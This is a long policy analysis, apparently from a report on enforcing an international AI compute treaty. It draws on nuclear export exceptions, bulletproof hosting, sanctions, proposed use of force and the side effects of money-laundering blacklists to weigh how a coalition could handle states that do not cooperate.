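Critics object that India got a better deal than countries that had followed the rules. India kept its nuclear weapons and still gained access to much of the same trade as countries such as South Korea and Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons and accept inspection of all their nuclear material. *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Singh, 2008) described the waiver as recognition of India's "impeccable non-proliferation credentials", but a country that had given up a weapons programme to qualify for trade could reasonably feel cheated.

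Imported fuel can also help a weapons programme without being used in it. Suppose a country has ten identical reactors but mines enough uranium for only five. If it opens six to inspection and imports their fuel, the other four need only four-fifths of the uranium it mines, and it can use the rest for weapons. All ten reactors can then run at full power, and inspectors would find nothing wrong at any site they visited.

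Something like this may have happened in India. By 2017 its eight uninspected reactors were running close to full capacity on domestic uranium, although a new uranium mill had also eased the shortage. IPFM's *Countries*, from a group of independent nuclear experts, reports that India still produces material for weapons in a reactor and an enrichment plant that inspectors cannot enter. Inspectors cover most of India's reactors but hardly any of its material that could be used in a bomb. *Countries* estimates that India has about 11 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which 0.4 tonnes is under inspection, though the total is uncertain by several tonnes and India probably produced much of it before 2008.

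The uninspected part of the programme is also growing. On 7 April 2026 the government announced that its 500-megawatt breeder reactor had achieved a sustained chain reaction, more than 15 years late (IPFM, *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality*, 2026). The reactor is not subject to IAEA inspection and could produce weapons-grade plutonium (The Pioneer, *India acquires capacity to operate a commercial-scale fast breeder nuclear reactor*).

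None of this proves that the waiver led India to build more bombs. SIPRI's *World nuclear forces* estimates that India had about 190 warheads in January 2026, ten more than a year earlier. Pakistan, which never received a waiver, had about 170. Without foreign fuel, India might have built just as many warheads but generated less electricity.

Nuclear trade with India grew slowly. In 2009 India's state nuclear company aimed for 60 gigawatts of capacity by 2032, but the government now expects about 22.5 gigawatts by 2031. India's 2010 law on liability for nuclear accidents conflicted with international conventions and limited foreign involvement. In February 2025, more than 16 years after the waiver, the United States and India were still discussing plans to build American-designed reactors. India replaced the liability law that December, and in August 2026 it was preparing to admit private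 and foreign investors, according to The Express Tribune's *India opens nuclear sector to proven foreign technology* (2026).

Some exporters were also slow to sell. Australia, which has about 28% of the world's uranium, signed an agreement with India in 2014 but did not complete the arrangements for sales until 9 July 2026 (Dutta, 2026, *Australia Finally Agrees to Sell Uranium to India After 12 Years*). The Nuclear Suppliers Group had allowed its members to sell to India, but each could still set its own conditions.

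### China's reactors in Pakistan

When China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, it had contracts to supply two reactors at Chashma in Pakistan. *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG* (Hibbs 2011) reports that, according to people who were present, China promised to sell Pakistan no more power reactors after those. By 2010 it was preparing to build two more.

China argued that its older agreement with Pakistan exempted the sales, since the 1992 rule did not apply to existing agreements. That agreement dated from 1986, had no end date and did not specify a number of reactors, according to CASS, a Pakistani think tank. Other governments asked China to explain, but they received only vague assurances and could not agree on a response.

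Hibbs wrote that China and Pakistan saw the Indian deal as a "game changer", and Hibbs (2013) suggested that they might be trying to win Pakistan the same access. The timing fits, but China had sold reactors to Pakistan before the waiver, and its legal argument did not depend on India. The waiver probably did more to weaken objections to the sales than to cause the sales. The United States had asked the other suppliers to set the rule aside for India, so it was in a poor position to insist on it for Pakistan.

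The sales have continued. China is building a fifth reactor at Chashma for about $4.8 billion, mostly financed with Chinese credit, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Chashma 5 safeguards approved*. The IAEA's board unanimously approved inspections there on 4 March 2026, as Dawn's *IAEA okays Pakistan’s application of safeguards at Chashma nuclear power plant* (2026) reported. Much like India, Pakistan now has foreign reactors under inspection and an uninspected weapons programme, but it never had to negotiate a waiver.

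India has been trying to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 2016. China and some European countries oppose its membership because it is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank. In June 2026, Slovakia promised a "constructive approach" to India's bid (*Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*, India Gazette). As a member, India could veto Pakistan's entry and any decision to end India's own exception. An AI coalition should therefore think carefully before giving a vote to a state that holds an exception.

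### Inspecting every site or only some

No AI agreement has had to make such an exception yet, so what follows is inference from the nuclear case. Belfield's proposed import certificates resemble the 1992 rule because they cover a country's whole system of oversight. An exception on the Indian model would let a non-party import chips for inspected data centres while keeping its other data centres closed to inspectors.

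Imported chips could free older ones, just as imported uranium frees domestic uranium. Suppose a host has 10,000 H100s, of which 6,000 do ordinary commercial work and 4,000 are available for a secret project. The coalition sells it 6,000 more for an inspected site. The host moves its commercial work there, and all 10,000 old chips become available for the secret project.

At 16-bit precision and 40% utilization, the time needed for a secret run of 10^24 FLOP would fall from about seven days to three. Partial inspection is nearly useless with a limit that low, because the host could already complete a forbidden run before the sale. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the time would fall from about 20 years to eight. The coalition would be worse off, but it might accept that in return for access to the host's largest sites.

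The coalition could prevent this substitution by selling one new chip for every old chip that the host places under inspection. To buy 6,000 new chips, the host would have to open the site that holds its 6,000 commercial chips, leaving only 4,000 chips outside inspection. Reviewers should also report the share of chips they can inspect, because the share of sites can be misleading, as India's case shows.

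A coalition that keeps the limit at 10^24 would need to inspect every sizeable cluster, including military ones. With 79 uninspected H100s, a military could do one run above the limit each year. A state that wants AI for its armed forces would probably refuse such inspections, as India refused to open its weapons sites. Full inspection is more realistic for a state that stays outside the treaty for other reasons, as Taiwan's nuclear arrangement shows.

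### What to ask for in return for chips

The coalition should ask for more than inspections. India agreed to follow the exporters' rules when selling its own nuclear goods, which made it less likely to supply the next outsider. A non-party that buys AI chips could similarly promise not to resell them and to turn away developers who want to exceed the limit.

A government can also make such promises without a special bargain. Any country can adopt the nuclear exporters' rules by writing to the IAEA, and many have aligned their export laws with them, according to *Statement by Ambassador Francisco Tropepi* (2026). An AI version would take little effort and might suit a careless host that needs a model law, but a letter alone should not be enough for that host to receive chips.

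The order of these steps matters more for chips than for uranium. A reactor needs fuel regularly, so an exporter keeps some influence for as long as the reactor runs. A chip supplier has much less influence after delivery, so inspectors should be at a site before the first shipment arrives. The coalition should also refuse to help a non-party stockpile spare chips, as India wanted to do with fuel.

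### Ending an exception

India's waiver has no expiry date and does not say that trade will stop after a nuclear test. If a member is worried, the group's governments must meet to discuss it. Granting the waiver required consensus, and the Arms Control Association points out that a group decision to cut off trade would too, so a single country could block it.

Some governments tried to make up for this with statements of their own. New Zealand said it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested, and Japan and Ireland said something similar. American law would also stop American nuclear trade with India after a test unless the president intervened. But India could buy from other exporters instead.

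An AI exception could expire every year unless the members renewed it. Because renewal would require consensus, any one member could end a bad exception. However, a company would hesitate to build a large data centre that might lose its supplier after a year, so the host would want some assurance of renewal. The coalition could promise renewal as long as inspectors had full access and their chip counts matched the host's records. If inspectors found a forbidden run or the host refused them entry, deliveries would stop automatically, and the host could appeal afterwards.

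The agreement should also state that inspections continue after deliveries end. Otherwise a host could treat the loss of supplies as permission to expel the inspectors when the coalition most needs them.

### Keeping one exception from becoming everyone's demand

The exporters' 2008 waiver named India and set no conditions that other countries could meet to qualify for one. Hibbs and two colleagues proposed instead setting criteria for any country that did not accept full inspection. They hoped this would give China and Pakistan a reason to bring their trade within the rules, but expected fierce opposition from governments that considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty's terms fixed.

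Those governments had a point, because published criteria could make staying outside the treaty a permanent and respectable choice. If a non-party could buy the same chips as a party to the AI treaty while opening only half its clusters to inspectors, some parties would ask why they had joined. An exception should therefore be a worse deal than membership, with inspections at least as strict and no vote on the rules.

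Agreeing on the criteria before anyone applies would help. Once a powerful member has a particular ally in mind, it will try to write criteria that the ally already meets. In a coalition led by the United States and China, each could also demand an exception for a friend in return for accepting the other's. Published criteria would make it easier for other members to object to that bargain, though they would not prevent it.

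Old contracts need the same attention, since China relied on one when it had no waiver. If an AI treaty exempted existing contracts, hosts and chip makers would hurry to sign large ones before it took effect. The treaty should list each exempt contract with the number of chips still to be delivered and a final delivery date. An open-ended exemption could let through a deal as large as the Emirates' 2025 plan.

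## Hosts that refuse to cooperate: lessons from offshore data hosting

India opened some of its reactors because it wanted foreign fuel, but that kind of bargain is hard to strike with a host whose whole business is refusing to cooperate. For more than twenty years, some internet companies have stored data or rented out servers while promising customers that they will ignore foreign courts and police. The most famous one failed even though governments did very little to bring it down, while some of the others lasted for years.

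### HavenCo on Sealand

Sealand is a wartime anti-aircraft platform in the North Sea, seven miles off the British coast and about 120 feet long. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, occupied it in the 1960s and declared it an independent principality. Britain and the United States do not recognise it, but in 1968 a British court acquitted Bates of firearms charges because the platform was outside British waters. *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (Grimmelmann, 2012) describes how two programmers, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, came to set up a data centre there. They had decided against the Caribbean island of Anguilla, where gambling and pornography were illegal and a court could close a company.

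Their company, HavenCo, opened in 2000 and offered to store almost anything that other countries prohibited. It banned spam, hacking, child pornography and the laundering of drug money. It promised armed guards, nitrogen-filled machine rooms that nobody could enter without breathing equipment, and network links to several countries. The founders thought revenue could reach $65 million by the end of its third year.

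HavenCo attracted about ten customers, most of them gambling sites. Ten customers on the cheapest plan, at $750 a month, would pay $90,000 a year, and the company would have needed more than 7,000 to meet its forecast. The nitrogen was a myth. The cable to England was late, and then the firm that provided service through it went bankrupt, causing a two-month outage. The backup satellite link was about as fast as a good home connection of the time.

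HavenCo also depended on the Bates family. In its business plan, the company said the family was unlikely to break their contract because it would "control Sealand" once it had moved in. In 2002 an entrepreneur proposed streaming films from the platform, and the family refused, fearing that the United States would push Britain to put pressure on Sealand. That November the family took over the company. Lackey says they broke the takeover agreement within days, kept his computers and never paid the $220,000 he was owed, but Bates's son Michael disputes this. Lackey could hardly sue, because a court that accepted the case would have undermined Sealand's claim to be beyond the reach of foreign courts. HavenCo's website went offline in 2008.

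The legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu attribute the failure to governments' power over banks and other companies that HavenCo's customers needed. Grimmelmann thinks this is only part of the explanation, and that HavenCo failed mainly because it had too little law to protect it from its own host. Both accounts fit some of the facts. No government cut the cable, but gambling companies had to set up businesses in the countries where they took payments, and they usually then rented servers there too.

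HavenCo's lack of customers is weak evidence about demand for an AI haven. Its service cost about ten times as much as hosting on land, and much of what one rich country prohibited was legal in another. A developer facing a nearly universal training limit would not have the option of moving to another rich country. HavenCo's trouble with its host is more relevant, because a developer who brought $50 million of chips to a state without independent courts would have far more to lose than Lackey did.

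### Bulletproof hosting and the states that tolerate it

"Bulletproof" hosting companies rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about these customers, who use the servers to send spam, control hijacked computers or publish stolen files. *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) reports that one provider, Virtualine, advertised hosting for "all illegal/black hat activities".

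These companies do not need a platform at sea. The security company Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) explains that early providers kept physical servers in countries with weak cybercrime laws. Criminals now typically rent temporary servers from cloud companies, so they can restore a service quickly after a seizure.

The people who run a hosting business have to live somewhere, and a government that leaves them alone can protect them better than Sealand could protect HavenCo. Intel 471 has known the identity of the man behind Media Land, a large Russian provider, since 2017, yet the company was still operating in late 2025. Western police could not arrest him in Russia without Russian help. In April 2026 his hosting service stopped working and his regular customers left. A court record showed that a Moscow court had put him under house arrest in a payment-fraud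 case.

The charges were not about hosting, and there is no evidence that foreign pressure led to them. Even so, the case suggests that the Russian authorities could have closed the business years earlier if they had wanted to.

### What disconnecting McColo achieved

McColo, a hosting company in California, had no such protection. Complaints about its customers had achieved little, but its two internet suppliers cut it off on 11 November 2008 after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation (Clayton, 2009, *How much did shutting down McColo help?*).

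McColo had hosted the controls of several botnets, networks of hijacked computers. These botnets sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to *Spam levels recover* (Martin, 2009). Without instructions, the hijacked computers stopped sending it. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam, recorded a fall of about 60% in spam.

Other estimates of the drop ranged from 5% to 90%, partly because people counted at different points. Spamhaus thinks the low figures probably came from companies that counted spam only after blocklists had removed much of it. Clayton found that different filters gave different results even at a single British internet provider. One filter rejected up to 900,000 messages a day to nonexistent addresses before the shutdown but only about 50,000 afterwards, a much larger fall than in total spam.

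Spam began to rise again after two weeks and, by Google's figures, was back at its old level in the second half of March 2009. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found a full recovery. If spam fell by 60% and then rose steadily for four months, the shutdown prevented about five weeks' worth of spam. Google's researchers thought the spammers were also building botnets that would better survive the loss of a host.

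That was still a good result for a decision by two companies. The same delay would help an AI coalition less, because stopping each spam message prevents a small harm, while a forbidden model is just as dangerous if it is finished five weeks late.

### Sanctions and official guidance in 2025 and 2026

Governments have recently put much more pressure on bulletproof hosts. The United States sanctioned one host, Aeza Group, on 1 July 2025. By November officials were accusing it of using front companies to avoid the sanctions, according to Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. On 19 November the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned another host, Media Land, three of its leaders and three affiliated businesses (Associated Press' *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025)).

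The same day, nine security agencies from six countries, led by the American agency CISA, published guidance for internet providers. CISA's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025) explains why providers cannot simply block every network that a bulletproof host uses. The host may share a network with lawful customers, and it can get a new network number within two to five business days. The agencies recommend narrower blocklists with regular reviews, and checks on new customers' identities and bank details. They hope to push criminals towards lawful hosts that answer police requests, but the guidance is voluntary.

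In May 2026, European police took down First VPN Service, which helped ransomware gangs hide their locations, and the United States sanctioned it in July (SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026)). Also in July, American prosecutors unsealed charges against three Russians and their hosting services over attacks that caused more than $62 million in losses, according to Law360's *'Bulletproof Hosting' Providers Indicted For Aiding Hacks*.

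In October the FBI seized Virtualine's web address. TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, had found that Virtualine received almost a fifth of the criminal money reaching the bulletproof hosts it tracked that year. But TRM Labs warned that the seizure did not prove the operator had stopped work or that customers had lost their servers (Kapko, 2026, *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*).

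Intel 471 concludes that these actions led a larger number of new providers to replace a few dominant ones, but did not reduce demand. The company sells information about such threats, so it has some interest in their continuing, but Aeza's front companies are consistent with its conclusion. It is unclear whether the sanctions reduced total crime, because the available figures cover payments and seizures, not attacks prevented.

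### Why a training site is harder to move

Bulletproof hosts recover easily because each server is worth little, while a training site is a much larger investment. The moving times in the table are rough estimates.

| | Server controlling a botnet | Cluster of 1,600 H100s | 100-megawatt data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A small monthly rent | About $50 million for the chips | About $3.4 billion |
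| Power | Less than a kilowatt | About 3 megawatts | 100 megawatts |
| Time to move | Hours | Weeks, if another site is ready | About two years, including construction |
| Need for an internet link | Constant | Little during training | Constant, if it serves remote customers |

Sealand could hardly have hosted even the 3-megawatt load in the middle column. A generator that burns a quarter of a litre of diesel per kilowatt-hour would need 18,000 litres a day to supply it, all brought by boat. A developer with $50 million of chips could afford a week's fuel, but the deliveries would be hard to hide from observers on the British coast.

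The cost of the chips also makes seizure far more effective. While a spammer who loses a server can rent another that afternoon, a developer who loses 1,600 chips has lost $50 million of equipment and may be unable to replace it if suppliers refuse to sell.

Identity checks should also work better for AI than for spam. Renting enough chips to finish the smallest forbidden run in a week costs about $1 million, as calculated earlier, so a lawful data centre can afford to investigate the customer, whereas it can't spend much time on someone renting a single cheap server.

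This advantage disappears when training ends. A run of 10^24 FLOP might produce a model with about 90 billion parameters, which at two bytes each take up 180 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. The finished model also needs far fewer chips to run than to train, so its owner can move it almost as easily as a spammer moves a server. A coalition therefore has to act before the run is complete.

### Splitting the work across small sites

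A developer might try to avoid a large site by training one model across many small ones. This would weaken the contrast with spam, because a small site needs no unusual building or power supply, and losing one would not end the project. The sites could also be in several countries, so there would be no single host government to pressure.

The version of the draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It tries to close this gap by counting chips as one cluster if they are networked to work on the same task, even in different buildings. It also bars governments from breaking up a cluster to keep it below the limit. These rules would make it illegal to split a run across sites, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected.

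Splitting a run between distant sites does not reduce the computing it needs, and the slower links would leave some chips waiting for results. If chips stood idle half the time, the developer would need twice as many or twice as long, although better methods could reduce the idle time.

More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and deliveries. If each of 100 sites independently has a 2% chance of being discovered in a given month, inspectors have an 87% chance of finding at least one that month. They could then question its staff and trace the seller of its chips, although the other sites might keep running in the meantime.

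A split run would also be vulnerable because it would depend on outside network links, as McColo's botnets did. A single-site run can continue without the internet, but separate sites cannot train one model together if no network company carries their traffic. Those companies might struggle to recognise the traffic, however, because encryption would hide its contents. Splitting would probably make a run slower and more expensive, but not impossible.

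### Cutting network links

If a host still refuses to cooperate after losing its chip supply and export markets, the coalition could tell its members' network companies to stop carrying traffic for the data centre. The companies could act within hours without entering the host's territory. The 100-megawatt site in the earlier example earns about $5 million a day in rent, and customers abroad would stop paying if they could not reach it.

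To make this routine, the agencies' guidance suggests that internet providers could block a bad network for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and renew the block until the company responsible confirms that it has removed the customers causing the trouble. Providers could write this rule into their contracts with one another. An AI coalition could require something similar for any data centre that refuses inspection.

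But disconnection would do little to stop a secret training run at a single site. The developer could bring in the training data on disks and carry the model out the same way. Even a brief reconnection might be enough to send the model out. McColo got back online for a few hours before the network company Telia cancelled the connection, and its botnets started sending spam again. At one gigabit a second, the 180-gigabyte model described above would take 24 minutes to send.

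The case for disconnecting a commercial data centre is fairly strong, but the case for cutting off a whole country is weak. A national cutoff would disrupt hospitals, banks and families that have nothing to do with the data centre, and neighbouring states or satellite companies might restore some links anyway. It would also hurt the coalition's own search, because informants would find it harder to make contact and remote checks of chips' locations would stop working.

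### Sanctions on people and companies

Financial sanctions can target the people who profit from a haven, for example by freezing the foreign accounts of a minister who takes private payments from a developer. They can also deter banks, equipment makers and engineers elsewhere from dealing with the haven. HavenCo's experience suggests that deterring banks matters, because customers who wanted to do business abroad needed them.

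Sanctions have not always stopped bulletproof hosts. Aeza allegedly kept operating through front companies, and Media Land's owner stayed in business for months after the sanctions. Front companies would be less useful to an AI developer who needed to buy thousands of chips, because a large purchase attracts more attention than a server rental. But sanctions would have little effect on a government that had already paid for its chips and wanted the model for its armed forces.

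### Force as a last resort

The draft treaty also allows "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, seizing chips, and military strikes on hardware. A member could use them against another member or a non-member if it had credible evidence that someone there was developing superintelligence, or was about to start, in breach of the treaty's limits.

Except in emergencies, the draft requires members to try milder penalties before taking these actions. The actions must be necessary and proportionate, and members must limit harm to civilians where practical. They may not use these actions to take territory or change a government. At the start, or as soon as security permits, they must publicly explain what they are targeting and what would make them stop.

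The argument for force depends on the belief that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. If that is true, a coalition that ruled out force would have no way to stop a host that could withstand every other penalty. The threat of force alone might also persuade some hosts to admit inspectors.

The legal basis is weak, however. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Governments have long disagreed about whether they may strike before an attack, and training a model is not obviously an attack. The members promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression, but a host outside the treaty has not, and it could fight back.

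The draft's trigger is also very broad, because its presumption about intent could make an unauthorised run slightly above 10^24 FLOP grounds for a strike. The proportionality requirement should rule out bombing a data centre over such a run, but governments would have to judge this quickly and perhaps on poor intelligence.

Whether a strike reduces the risk of catastrophe depends largely on how dangerous the particular run is. Suppose the run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war, and a strike would stop it but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting such a war. Striking would then be about ten times as risky as leaving the run alone. If the run's own risk were 1 in 100, the strike would cut the risk by about 90%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Scher and colleagues report that many experts see around a 10% chance of future AI causing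 human extinction, but that figure covers AI development as a whole and gives little guidance on a single run.

Some uses of force are less dangerous than others. Seizing a shipment of chips in a member's own port may need only a customs officer. A cyberattack could delay a training run without killing anyone, although the host might mistake it for preparation for war. An air strike could kill staff and still miss a copy of the model. A strike would be most dangerous if the host had a nuclear-armed protector, which might retaliate to show that it would keep its other promises of protection.

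The draft lets a single member decide to act, and its Executive Council reviews the decision only afterwards. Requiring American and Chinese approval beforehand would reduce the risk of a clash between them, but it would also give each a veto.

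## Harm to poor countries and the legitimacy of lists

Most people in a listed country had no part in the policy that put it on the list, but shopkeepers, hospitals and migrants' families are harmed if banks or cloud companies respond to the listing by leaving. Governments have made this complaint about money-laundering lists for years, and they could make it about a list of AI havens too.

Listed governments also object to who writes the rules. FATF's members are mostly rich or large, but they expect almost every country to follow their standards. In June 2025 FATF's two lists included 12 African countries and only three places in the "Global North", according to Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* (2025). The imbalance had shrunk by November 2026, when only Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan remained of the 12. Russia was still on neither list.

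Reviews also partly measure how well a country is administered. A small country can fail because it has few prosecutors, even if little dirty money passes through it, while a large financial centre with capable officials gets better grades despite handling far more dirty money. FATF's 2024 criteria now spare many of the smallest and poorest countries, but an AI list could repeat the mistake if it required a chip register and trained inspectors, because a state with no large cluster could then fail.

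### How far banks have withdrawn

Banks almost everywhere have lost correspondent links, which they use to make foreign payments, and some of the steepest losses have been in small island states. The table uses figures from CPMI (2023), a committee of central banks hosted by the Bank for International Settlements. The figures show how many foreign banks received payment messages from each region, counting each bank once for every pair of countries.

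| Region sending payments | Fall in links, 2011 to 2022 | Links left in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia (including Fiji and Vanuatu) | 62.6% | 564 |
| Polynesia (including Samoa and Tonga) | 54.0% | 292 |
| Caribbean | 52.1% | 1,596 |
| Micronesia | 43.9% | 23 |
| Eastern Africa | 38.1% | 2,763 |
| Northern Europe | 35.8% | 18,427 |
| Western Africa | 22.5% | 2,216 |
| Northern America | 19.4% | 8,709 |

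Northern Europe lost more than a third of its correspondent banking links but still had over 18,000. Micronesia had 23, so a decision by one or two foreign banks could affect a whole country. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* calls the region's links "unsustainably low".

Complete isolation is rare, however. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, looked at nearly 46,000 pairs of countries. In at least 14% of pairs, banks had a direct link; in 74% they could route a payment through one other country, and in 6% through two. Eight destinations could not receive payments by these routes, and four Pacific islands could not send them either.

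Payments that take longer routes can cost more. The IMF working paper *Loss of Correspondent Banking Relationships in the Caribbean* found little damage to the region's economies as a whole, partly because banks had several correspondents or found new ones. But the cost of services rose substantially. In the Pacific, the losses seem to have been worst for small local banks, according to the Australian central bank's *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023).

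Migrants sending money home are among the people most exposed to these costs. At the end of 2024, sending $200 to sub-Saharan Africa cost about $16 on average, compared with $9 for South Asia, according to World Bank figures. Bank withdrawal probably explains only part of that difference, because Africa lost 34% of its correspondent links, the same share as Europe outside the east. Rice and von Peter found that remittance costs fell in most countries even as links disappeared. Nearly all countries lost correspondents, including every country where costs rose. In Somalia, where remittances are worth more than a quarter of the economy, even a short interruption could leave families without money for food.

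The evidence on charities is thinner. *FATF's Revised Inclusion Guidance*, from CGAP, a research partnership that works on financial services for poor people, names non-profit organisations and refugees among those whom banks turn away. But it doesn't show how many charities lost accounts, or how many of those losses followed a listing.

### What the lists caused

Banks left for several reasons. In a survey that Rice and von Peter cite, about 40% said they had ended relationships because their business strategy changed, and about a third because the relationships were no longer profitable. Only 22% named compliance or reputation. These answers overlap, since the cost of checking customers is one reason a relationship becomes unprofitable.

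Losses in individual countries also fit poorly with the idea that FATF's lists drove the withdrawal. According to CPMI, Anguilla lost 78% of its links and Bermuda 72% between 2011 and 2022, though FATF listed neither in those years. Angola, which was on the grey list until 2016, lost 35%, less than Austria's 41%.

Rice and von Peter tried to separate the causes by comparing many countries. The average country in their sample lost 24% of its correspondents between 2012 and 2018. Repeated listing by FATF as high-risk was associated with a further loss of about 20 percentage points, while a short stay on the list had little or no effect. On these figures, a repeatedly listed country with 100 links would lose about 44, including 24 it would have lost anyway.

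Even the other 20 may not all be due to the list, since a bank could learn about a country's weak controls from its published review. *Challenges in Correspondent Banking in the Small States of the Pacific*, an IMF paper by Alwazir, Jamaludin and colleagues (2017), names weak controls as one cause of withdrawal. But banks sometimes treat a whole region as risky, so a listing could also lead an unlisted neighbour to lose its links, and a comparison between the two countries would miss that loss.

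The list may therefore have done less harm than the rules behind it. Fines for helping money launderers give banks a reason to avoid poor and unfamiliar customers, even in countries that FATF has never listed. An AI coalition could cause the same kind of harm without publishing a list, by fining cloud companies that serve prohibited customers.

Listing can also make a government or its banks too strict. RUSI's *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, based on interviews in Nigeria and other previously listed countries, argues that the rush to get off the list harms ordinary customers more than the listing itself. For example, new identity rules can shut out people without documents. The paper acknowledges that nobody has consistent figures on the size of this effect.

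### The European list of 2019

The complaint that lists spare powerful states was tested most clearly in 2019. On 13 February the European Commission (2019) published a money-laundering blacklist based on its own assessments instead of FATF's. It named 23 countries and territories, including 11 that FATF had not listed. The 11 included Saudi Arabia, Panama and four American territories, one of them Puerto Rico. European banks would have had to apply extra checks to customers with links to any place on the blacklist.

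The US Treasury said the same day that it did not expect American banks to take the list into account. It complained that the Commission had given only cursory reasons and had warned the territories just days in advance, according to International Adviser's *Swift backlash against EU's anti-money laundering blacklist*. The law firm Harneys noted that FATF's president, Marshall Billingslea, who was also a Treasury official, asked whether a list made without FATF would undermine the organization.

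King Salman of Saudi Arabia wrote to every EU leader, and his government threatened to cut contracts with EU countries, as Guarascio (2019) reported for Reuters. Britain and France led the opposition to Saudi Arabia's listing. On 7 March the EU's governments unanimously rejected the whole list. The Council of the EU (2019), which represents them, said the process had not been transparent and had not respected the listed countries' right to be heard.

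Five days later, on 12 March 2019, the responsible commissioner, Věra Jourová, defended the list in a European Parliament debate. She said the Commission had consulted EU governments on its method and had contacted the listed countries after approving its preliminary findings on 23 January. That left them three weeks to respond. Sven Giegold, a Green member, said EU governments had raised no objection to the method for months and still had not disputed any country's assessment. Markus Ferber, a conservative, said he had often heard that some countries should be left out because they were important allies.

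The governments' stated reason was a good one, because three weeks is too short for a country to answer a serious accusation. But events the following year suggest that it was not their main reason. In May 2020 the Commission proposed a new list without Saudi Arabia or the American territories. It added 12 countries that FATF had already listed, including Botswana, Mauritius and Mongolia, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission ready to update its list of high-risk non-member states*. Many of the newly listed countries protested that they had received no notice and no chance to contest the decision, as EIAS's *Is the European Commission Contradicting its Own Principles* (2020) reported, but this time the EU's governments did not object.

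The comparison is imperfect, because the 12 countries had already been through FATF's process and the EIAS article is an opinion piece. Still, the right to be heard mattered much more when the listed country bought European weapons.

Morse, writing in Good Authority, thinks the 2019 list was bound to fail once two of the world's largest financial sectors opposed it. She adds that leaving out Russia and the Cayman Islands made it easier for the listed countries to call the list unfair. An AI coalition would face a worse version of this problem, because the states with the most computing power would also be the hardest to list.

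### Replies and reforms

FATF's main reply is that de-risking goes against its standards. It advises that the least burdensome measure that works is usually best, according to CGAP's *Revised FATF Guidance on Inclusion Finalized*. FATF can fairly say that it never told banks to leave the Pacific. But under the rules it promotes, a bank can be fined heavily for accepting a bad customer but not for refusing a good one, so FATF should have expected banks to refuse many customers.

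Defenders of lists also point out that weak controls hurt people, many of them in poor countries whose officials steal public money and hide it abroad. Transparency International EU's *The EU should hold firm on dirty money blacklist* (2019) urged governments to keep the 2019 list for this reason. Lists do change laws. Morse found that more than three-quarters of the roughly 60 countries listed since 2010 had substantially tightened theirs.

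FATF has taken the side effects more seriously in the 2020s. It started a programme of work on them, made access to financial services a priority for 2024 to 2026, and changed its standards in February 2025 (FATF 2025). FATF now gives countries more encouragement to allow simpler checks for low-risk customers, which could help someone with a small account and no passport. CGAP welcomes the new guidance but says it does not explain how banks can avoid overreacting to FATF's mandatory rules, which leave less room for judgement.

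It is hard to tell whether these changes have helped. The CPMI's promised series of reviews ended with the data for 2022, before most of the reforms. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, found that access to cross-border payments was still broad worldwide but remittances were still expensive. Komai reported that an Asian Development Bank official told the bank's annual meeting in Samarkand that the loss of correspondent banks was still a growing problem in the Pacific.

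### Countries that already have little computing power

The AI equivalent of de-risking would be a chip seller or cloud company leaving a whole country because checking customers there cost too much. No AI list exists, so nobody has measured this, but many countries would have little computing power of their own to use instead. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes 2026) cites Epoch AI's 2025 estimates that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI clusters and China about 15%. The rest of the world, including all of Europe and the Gulf states, had the remaining 10%.

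*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, is older but gives the most detailed count by country. It covers the cloud regions (groups of linked data centres in one area) where the six largest American and Chinese cloud companies offered AI chips in October 2023.

| Place | Cloud regions with AI chips | Newest chip on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 27 | A100 (2020) |
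| United States | 22 | H100 (2023) |
| European Union | 11 | H100, in the Netherlands only |
| Latin America | 6 | V100 (2017) |
| Africa | 1, in South Africa | V100 (2017) |
| Caribbean and Pacific island states | 0 | None |

These numbers leave out private clusters and Google's own chips, and companies have built a great deal since. They also count places rather than chips, so they understate the American lead. A country without a cloud region can still rent chips abroad, much as a bank without a direct link can send a payment through a third country. But it would lose that access if the cloud companies stopped accepting its customers.

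Small countries would be the easiest for companies to drop. Suppose a cloud company has 200 business customers in a small country and makes $500 a year from each, or $100,000. If a listing forces it to spend $800 a year checking each customer, it loses $60,000 a year by keeping them all, even if every one is harmless. It would probably keep a few of the largest and close the other accounts. In a country with 20,000 such customers, it could spread the cost of a local compliance office among them and might find cheaper ways to check them.

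Gomes argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative pushes people towards smuggled chips, providers with weaker oversight, and models they can download and run themselves. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. The case shows that determined buyers find other suppliers, but it is weak evidence of what a clinic in Samoa would do. The argument is stronger for ordinary use than for training, because a clinic that lost its cloud service could download a small model and run it locally. The coalition would then know less about AI use in that country than before.

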